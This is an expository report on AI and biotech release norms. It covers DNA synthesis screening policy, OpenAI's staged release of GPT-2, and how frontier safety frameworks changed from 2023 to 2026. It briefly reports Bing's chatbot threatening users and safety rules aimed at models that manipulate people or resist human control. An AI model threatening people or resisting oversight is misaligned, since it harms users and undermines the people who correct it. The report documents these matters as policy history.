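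Many major suppliers screen DNA orders voluntarily, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American think tank AEI. A disaster traced to synthetic DNA would damage the whole industry, and a supplier that ships a legally controlled sequence to an unauthorised customer may be liable. These reasons to screen apply most strongly to large, well-known companies.

Screening by the major suppliers can give a false sense of safety, because someone planning an attack can order from a company that doesn't screen. IFP describes a model in which screening has almost no benefit when only a few companies do it, and the benefit rises quickly only after 50% to 60% of companies screen. IFP sets a target of 80% of companies, which is much harder to reach than 80% of orders when a few large firms fill most orders.

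### What the test orders found

The best-known test came from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the team, with FBI approval, had ordered DNA encoding parts of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped it. According to Epstein and colleagues, twelve of the suppliers belonged to the IGSC. Only two suppliers did not ship the DNA, so at least ten IGSC members must have done so.

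The consortium called the study misleading. It said that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer. If so, the study is weaker evidence of how suppliers would treat an unknown customer. But Esvelt described a much less reassuring customer in his testimony, so the two sides also disagree about the facts.

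Other evidence supports the general finding but is harder to check. IFP mentions several unpublished studies with industry and government that also found screening inadequate. The people who ran them withheld the results to avoid exposing particular weaknesses. IFP's authors helped with one of the studies and reviewed two others, but they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. They also had a short fragment of Ebola DNA sent to their shared office without being questioned, but they placed only one order.

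Price competition better explains why some firms don't screen than why consortium members screen orders and ship them anyway. Governments had never specified in enough detail which sequences a supplier should flag, so companies used different databases. Kane and Parker, cited by Epstein and colleagues, interviewed 18 companies, found that their methods varied, and blamed a lack of standardised oversight. The consortium tested companies when they joined but did not require another test later. Competition can still make the effects of vague government guidance worse, because a firm that flags more orders than its rivals also turns away more legitimate customers.

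Keeping test results secret weakens the usual way of enforcing a norm, because colleagues and customers can't shun a careless supplier they can't identify. But publishing the supplier's name would show attackers where to order. For that reason, IFP even advises against public lists of companies that do screen. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposes a compromise in which testers place orders in the normal way and publish anonymised results. This would measure the industry's performance without risking any one company's reputation.

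### American rules for federally funded buyers

The US government first issued the screening norm as voluntary guidance, then made it a condition of research grants. The later rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

| Rule | Who should screen | What a supplier risks by not screening |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Sellers of double-stranded DNA | No penalty under the guidance |
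| 2023 guidance | Sellers of most synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of benchtop machines | No penalty under the guidance |
| 2024 framework | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Losing those customers, though suppliers vouched for themselves |
| 2026 policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Losing those customers after government tests |

The 2010 guidance added little pressure, and some people in the industry thought it was weaker than what companies were already doing. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute nevertheless found that compliance was widespread. It also suggested that requiring federal grantees to use suppliers that screened would give companies a stronger incentive to comply, because grantees bought so much DNA.

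The 2024 framework followed that advice and was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. It influenced some companies before then. IFP reports that a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. But on 5 May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months to do so, and Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who no longer knew which rules applied.

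The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded life scientists may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of DNA or RNA with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaches the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution.

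Government testing is a large improvement on letting suppliers vouch for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change real progress. But Endy also warned that NIST has much to do before the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that many benchtop machines are already in use, and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back.

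Like the July 2026 policy on pathogen research, this one depends on federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes. A supplier that serves only private customers has no such reason to screen and can still undercut the firms that do.

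### Companies that want a law

Suppliers have asked Congress to close this gap. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Gammack also signed, and wants audits and real consequences for companies that ignore the rules.

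Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the main bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that make it in the United States to screen orders and customers, regardless of who paid for the research. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill includes audits and adversarial tests. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November, NTI hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

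A milder bill, H.R. 3029, has gone further, reaching the Senate in July 2026. According to BillTrack50, it would give NIST $5 million a year to develop screening standards. The House Science Committee recommends it as a way to improve security "without heavy-handed regulation", since the standards would be voluntary. Better standards would help suppliers that already want to screen, but competitors could still save money by ignoring them.

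Critics of mandatory screening also doubt that it would prevent much harm. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that such rules are largely for show because research institutions already supervise the work. Other sceptics say that making a pathogen takes practical skill that a DNA order does not supply. Gronvall, who supports screening, notes that there are other ways to obtain or alter dangerous organisms. These objections point to limits on what screening can achieve, but institutional supervision does little to stop buyers who work outside an institution.

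Another worry is that large suppliers could use regulation to keep out small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, accept that established firms can more easily afford the costs. They recommend public standards and outside screening services so that small firms do not have to build their own systems. AEI argues that uniform standards would make regulatory capture less likely.

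The companies' request fits both motives for supporting regulation. They already screen orders, so a law would cost them less than it would cost a newcomer, which is consistent with seeking protection from competition. But audits and test orders would also expose failures among established companies, including consortium members that shipped orders in the MIT test. A firm that only wanted to burden its rivals would have more reason to ask for a simple rule that let suppliers certify their own screening.

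### Britain and the European Union

In October 2024, Britain published guidance similar to the American guidance of 2023. It covers suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines, and asks suppliers to have customers update their information every 18 months. Compliance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that Britain has nothing comparable to the American funding condition. According to IFP, the government has since named mandatory screening a priority.

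The European Commission proposed a binding screening rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. An American supplier with no European sales and no federally funded customers would still be free to skip screening.

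## Staged release of language models, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI tried to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, but other laboratories could build much the same model themselves. OpenAI published the last of the weights that November. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how, by 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version in an hour and a half. OpenAI was still a non-profit when it announced GPT-2, so the case covers the years before and after the main sponsor of staged release had a product to sell.

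### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue almost any passage a user begins. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, lists the uses that worried its staff: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first.

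OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, and admitted that it was unsure of the decision. Howard (2019) made the same comparison a day later in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, arguing that a warning gives people time to prepare. The parallel is incomplete because no software patch could stop readers from believing a fake article. The delay could only give researchers time to work on detection and the public time to grow more sceptical.

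OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews, quotes some of them under pseudonyms. A senior employee thought researchers had to start changing their publication habits while this still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready when it mattered. The same employee recalled a post by Google researchers that mentioned generating long, realistic articles. OpenAI wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. Rivalry between laboratories therefore affected this norm from the start, though at first it gave OpenAI a reason to announce its restraint early.

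### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May, it adopted staged release and planned to share the larger versions privately with selected researchers.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave for the release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
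| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and the risk was well below that of the full model |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the text only slightly more convincing |

OpenAI wanted to use the time between GPT-2 releases to gather evidence for the next release decision. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. In an early test, for which a person picked the better samples, 72% of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In August 2019, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and said in the same announcement that such results had made it more cautious.

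A later Cornell study tested text that had not been selected by humans. People gave the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to publish the largest. That reasoning holds only if it had been safe to publish the 774-million-parameter model, which accounted for most of the increase in credibility.

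Other partners looked for specific harms. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on writings by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and found it could produce consistent propaganda for each. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector classified 95% of both machine-written and human-written posts correctly. It would flag 95 of the machine-written posts, but also 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working detection system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

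OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by monitoring websites and forums with a history of disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it. The people discussing it seemed to lack the skill. The paper also says that state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, and that such groups are hard to observe. OpenAI's monitoring was therefore least informative about the most dangerous users. The 774-million-parameter model had also been public for only eleven weeks when OpenAI released the largest one. The lack of evidence of harm gave OpenAI some reason to go ahead with that release, but not a strong one.

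### Replication within months

A stronger reason was that the model was easy to replicate. Howard had estimated in February that renting enough computers to train the full model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected other organisations to need at least a couple of months to replicate it.

On 22 August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published a model of the same size and nearly the same quality as OpenAI's largest GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large language models to recognise machine-written text. Anyone could download this rough equivalent for the last 75 of the 264 days that OpenAI withheld its own model. Shevlane estimates that staged release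 delayed malicious users by four to seven months.

Salesforce, a business software company, went further in September by publishing CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output users could steer more easily. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), by Salesforce researchers, argues that voluntary moratoria by scientists have proved ineffective. The recombinant DNA pause is a counterexample, but it was short, and students could not have repeated the biologists' work on rented computers.

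Connor Leahy decided in June to keep his own copy of GPT-2 private, and he seems to have done so more to support a norm of caution than because of the model's risk. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, described about 200 hours of work and promised to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI explained the possible misuses to him, but he told Shevlane that he was still inclined to publish. He changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but argued that caution now would make caution easier when models became dangerous. Leahy also gave up less than he had first thought, because his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. In *Addendum* he admitted several beginner's mistakes in testing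 it.

OpenAI's terms encouraged some of the replication. Its standard agreement with research partners barred commercial use, required an update every four weeks and let OpenAI block a publication on safety grounds. By August only four organisations had become partners. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, wanted to study machine-written propaganda. Its leader, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered only restricted access to a smaller version, so the team built its own model, Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. If OpenAI had vetted and admitted more researchers, there might have been fewer copies, but each extra recipient would also have made a leak more likely.

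### Who followed OpenAI, and for how long

In August 2019 OpenAI said that the Allen Institute and Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, had adopted similar staged releases. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a model as large as the largest GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345 million parameter version of its model, although it thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Microsoft withheld a 17 billion parameter model early in 2020.

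Companies kept to the norm at least as well as universities did. Shevlane suggests this was because companies can stop their researchers from publishing and employ people who worry about bad press, while universities have little power over what students put online. The companies also lost no customers by waiting, because none of them depended on publishing a large model's weights.

The agreement weakened quickly after the Brown release. The Grover team published its largest model in September, explaining that other large models were already public. One of Shevlane's sources at OpenAI admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision in November. This was a small case of unravelling in which each release reduced the good that further waiting could do, rather than increasing what a firm lost by waiting, as in the five-firm example.

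Commercial competition did contribute, through the companies that sell computing. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all used Google's cloud computers. Google gave Leahy computing that he valued at about $43,000 and the Brown students about $500,000 worth, most of which they spent on unsuccessful attempts. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran most easily on its own chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Google also asked the students to release their model quietly. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish its training code, because a chip seller earns more when more people train large models, regardless of what the original model's developer would prefer.

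Replication would probably have happened without this rivalry, but later. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have trained the model for under $10,000.

### The critics' case

Many machine learning researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Among the early reactions collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while obstructing science, and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote that withholding the model inflated its reputation and prevented replication. OpenAI could have enjoyed the attention and still been sincere. Shevlane points out that any laboratory that warns about its own work faces accusations of publicity-seeking, because calling a model dangerously capable also claims credit for a breakthrough.

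The scientific objection was that researchers could not check OpenAI's results without the model. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The detection research only partly supports him. Solaiman and colleagues got better results from a detector built on RoBERTa, a published model not designed to write text, than from one built on a version of GPT-2 of similar capacity. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train such a detector, and OpenAI had published these for all four model sizes in May. But researchers who wanted to retrain the largest model, as an attacker might, needed its weights.

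Other reactions to the experiment were supportive or mixed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, and CSET found that reactions in policy circles were largely positive. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority were more likely to support a review of ethical risks before publication.

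Jack Clark, who had defended the policy as OpenAI's policy director, later qualified his view. In a 2024 retrospective quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He still thought governments should monitor the technology more systematically, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019.

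### Selling access to GPT-3

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, it set up a for-profit company in March 2019 and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. It still completed the staged release in November, so new investors alone did not end the practice. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product on sale, so the schedule did not delay any sales.

GPT-3 was the first model OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and in June opened an API, which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. The model's 175 billion parameters stayed with OpenAI. This let the company monitor what people asked, vet developers before they launched products, and cut off anyone who broke its rules, none of which it could do with copies of GPT-2 on other people's computers.

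OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for this arrangement. One employee told Shevlane that the API followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". Another said it began in early 2020 as an internal research tool, until colleagues noticed that it might make a product and that their agreement with Microsoft gave them a reason to earn money. Neither easy replication nor new evidence of harm explains the change well. Training GPT-3 took more than a hundred times as much computing as training GPT-2, so it was much harder to copy, and OpenAI could charge for access partly because few others could offer the same thing.

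According to the employee who described the API's origins, OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for some months, partly out of concern about the race towards more general AI. He found the wait uncomfortable because another laboratory might have published first.

The API let outsiders query GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, and Shevlane credits this arrangement with bringing in more researchers than the GPT-2 partnerships had. But outsiders could not examine the weights or see what customers were doing with the model. OpenAI now held the best evidence about misuse and decided how much of it to publish. GPT-2's staged release had also given outsiders a chance to report their findings before the next, larger version came out. With GPT-3, OpenAI staged access by user group instead of model size, without pauses for public study. It admitted customers and researchers from a waiting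 list until November 2021, and it alone decided how fast to admit them.

Some researchers tried to restore these safety norms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford University, recommended independent audits during a staged release. A neutral board would choose who got early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering result. Developers did not adopt the idea, which would have required them to let outsiders influence launch dates just as those dates were beginning to affect revenue.

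### Open copies and the joint principles of 2022

Volunteers set out to copy GPT-3 almost at once. In 2020 Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private to protect a norm, helped found EleutherAI, which published larger models, one with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. He was still worried about advanced AI, and told Shevlane that OpenAI had done something extremely dangerous by showing how well larger models worked. EleutherAI argued that safety researchers needed models whose internals they could examine. Its members had no product to sell, so competition for customers does not explain their decision to publish, though cloud companies again supplied the computing power.

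The scale of the models delayed these efforts more than persuasion did. Meta offered a model of GPT-3's size to approved researchers in May 2022, and the international group BigScience published another in July. Outsiders took about two years to match GPT-3 in size, compared with about six months for the largest GPT-2.

Staged release was fragile when a developer planned to publish a model's weights. In 2022, the start-up Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and intended to publish the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later. The same paper estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

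In June 2022 three companies that sold access to language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published joint principles for deploying them. The companies asked developers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintended harm and work with people outside the company. They suggested writing rules for users, monitoring use, approving applications and documenting each model's known weaknesses. The three were competitors, so the agreement is some evidence that rivalry had not yet prevented co-operation.

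The agreement was also easy to keep. A company can monitor its users if it sells access to a model but not if it publishes the weights, so the principles mostly described what the signatories' business already allowed. They did not include releasing a small model first or waiting for outside research, and there was no penalty for ignoring them.

### ChatGPT and the replies to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, without first publishing a smaller version for outsiders to study. The *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI's managers had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. ChatGPT's success then put pressure on companies that had been waiting to release their own chatbots.

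Google had a conversational model called LaMDA from 2021 but offered the public only restricted demonstrations. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Google executives told staff the company had to move more carefully than a start-up because a mistake would do more damage to its reputation. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described plans to speed up internal safety and fairness reviews and to "recalibrate" the risk Google was willing to take. On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Its advertisement for Bard included a false statement about a space telescope.

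The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Within days, users published long conversations in which Bing's chatbot declared its love for them or threatened them, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

Competition explains these launches better than it explains anything that happened to GPT-2. Google had the technology before ChatGPT appeared, and easy replication cannot explain the timing because Google was not publishing the model's weights. ChatGPT's first weeks provided some evidence that millions of people could use a chatbot without a disaster, but that was too short a time to reveal much about slow or hidden harms. Google was also reported to be accepting more risk, rather than to have found that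 the risk was lower. The sequence fits the prediction that a firm stops delaying a release soon after a rival launches.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The Grover team had reasoned similarly in 2019. For a company with investors, this reason is hard to separate from the wish not to fall behind competitors.

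### The LLaMA leak and the GPT-4 report

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use, an arrangement that resembled OpenAI's 2019 partnerships but reached far more people. About a week later somebody posted a link that let anyone download the weights. The leak happened because a single recipient could defeat the restriction, not because of competition, and Meta could not recall the files. In mid-March researchers at Stanford turned the smallest LLaMA model into a capable assistant for less than $600.

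When OpenAI withheld the weights of the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, it still published the model's size and a description of how it worked. The technical report for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told the Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change.

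OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months before the launch testing and changing it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. It also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the race among developers, and reported that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on rivals to hurry. OpenAI did not wait that long, and by the launch Microsoft had already been running GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks. Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in the month of the launch that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do.

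### What remained of the norm

By 2023, developers had stopped publishing a small model first and waiting for outsiders to study it before publishing a larger one. They skipped this process openly and did not have to explain themselves to their peers. It is less certain whether the wider field lost a norm, since only a handful of laboratories had followed OpenAI's example, and only for a few months.

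OpenAI ended its staged release of GPT-2 because others had replicated the model, which made further waiting nearly pointless, and because it had found too little misuse to justify more delay. Commercial competition did not cause that decision, but selling access to models later made staged release hard to revive. Once a company earned money from a model through an API, it had little reason to publish the weights of any version, large or small, so outsiders had no sequence of releases to study.

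Two parts of the norm survived at companies that sold access to their models. These companies kept their most capable weights private and had selected outsiders test models before launch. Some later wrote this testing into their frontier safety frameworks. Keeping weights private also protects revenue, so it is weak evidence of what these companies would do if caution cost them money. Testing takes time, but the company chooses the testers, the deadline and what to publish. In 2019 researchers could read OpenAI's reasons for each step of GPT-2's release and test them on the model it had just released, but when GPT-4 launched in March 2023 they could not find out how large it was.

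## Release and safety commitments at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, the largest AI companies began to publish rules for when they would hold a model back. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's staff had decided on each release of GPT-2 separately, whereas a framework in principle settles such decisions in advance. It also covers a model's training and internal use.

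Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging the other two companies to publish theirs, though the British government was also asking leading companies to publish their safety policies in autumn 2023.

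At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This was closer to a shared norm than any single company's policy, because rivals had made the same promise in public. However, each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

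### What each company promised

| Text | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Use interim measures, and pause training if they fall short | May lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Follow its strictest recommendations only if confident that rivals do too |
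| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release if the remaining risk is above "medium", no further development if it is above "high" | No comparable clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a "high" capability model without adequate safeguards, which a "critical" one needs during development too | May adjust its safeguards on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Put release or development on hold, or add further checks | No comparable clause |
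| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case | Its own adoption of the rules may depend on theirs |

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in September 2025, added rules about models that manipulate people or resist human control. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and left it to the company's ordinary usage rules.

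The clauses about rivals show the influence of competition most clearly. OpenAI's 2025 text allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would slow the unravelling described in the five-firm example, since OpenAI could not quietly drop to the rival's level. But the clause still ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful company with a powerful model, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

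Anthropic had a similar clause first, in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. The clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. If five companies reason this way, each can cite the other four to justify weaker safeguards, and the total risk may be much larger than any of them would have accepted alone, even if each company adds little.

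### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it described a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

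In May 2025, days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it amended their security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

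The new policy replaces the old one's single set of requirements with two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it will not promise to follow alone. The difference is clearest for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. This would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats.

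Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It adds that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

By the criteria used here for other norms, this is a narrowing rather than a revision prompted by new evidence. No finding showed that the models were safer than Anthropic had assumed in 2023. Instead, rivals and governments had not joined in as it had expected. The uncertainty about thresholds is a finding about risk, but it is a reason to doubt the tests, and Anthropic says it responded to such doubts by applying the stricter safeguards anyway.

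Anthropic also describes the old policy as unconditional, which is only partly right given the 2024 footnote. More importantly, the default has changed. The strict rule used to apply until a reckless rival appeared, whereas version 3.0 binds Anthropic to the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. That is hard to establish with several companies in two countries.

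Anthropic gave up the old promise before it was seriously tested, because of the burden that keeping it might impose later. The company had applied its ASL-3 safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost, and it acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop alone, had not yet arisen.

Parts of the replacement policy are stricter than before. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, in some cases with an outside review, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. But it calls these goals "not hard commitments", and it issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026. Outsiders can hold a company to its policy only if the text stays the same long enough for them to compare it with what the company does.

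### Testing time and late reports

The frameworks left each company to decide how long testing should take. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week before a planned launch. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers now had only days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

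OpenAI's answer is partly reasonable, since software can now run tests in a day that took people weeks in 2022. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months.

Safety reports also arrived late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases, the company decided whether its release counted as "experimental" or "frontier", and therefore whether its own rule applied.

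Some researchers still defended the norm of publishing a safety report. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it, and xAI published a report in August. The critics worked for competitors and lost nothing by complaining, but xAI would have had little reason to respond if the norm had lapsed completely.

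Anthropic gave outsiders much better access in 2026. Staff from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and Accenture received "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The evaluators' job includes checking that Anthropic keeps its commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

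Some evidence suggests that the access is real. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily and, unlike a bank with its supervisors, could end their access.

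### Models that Anthropic kept from the public

In April 2026, an AI company again withheld a model from the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said that it could not release the model publicly because hackers might use it. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders of important software, much as OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with a few partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

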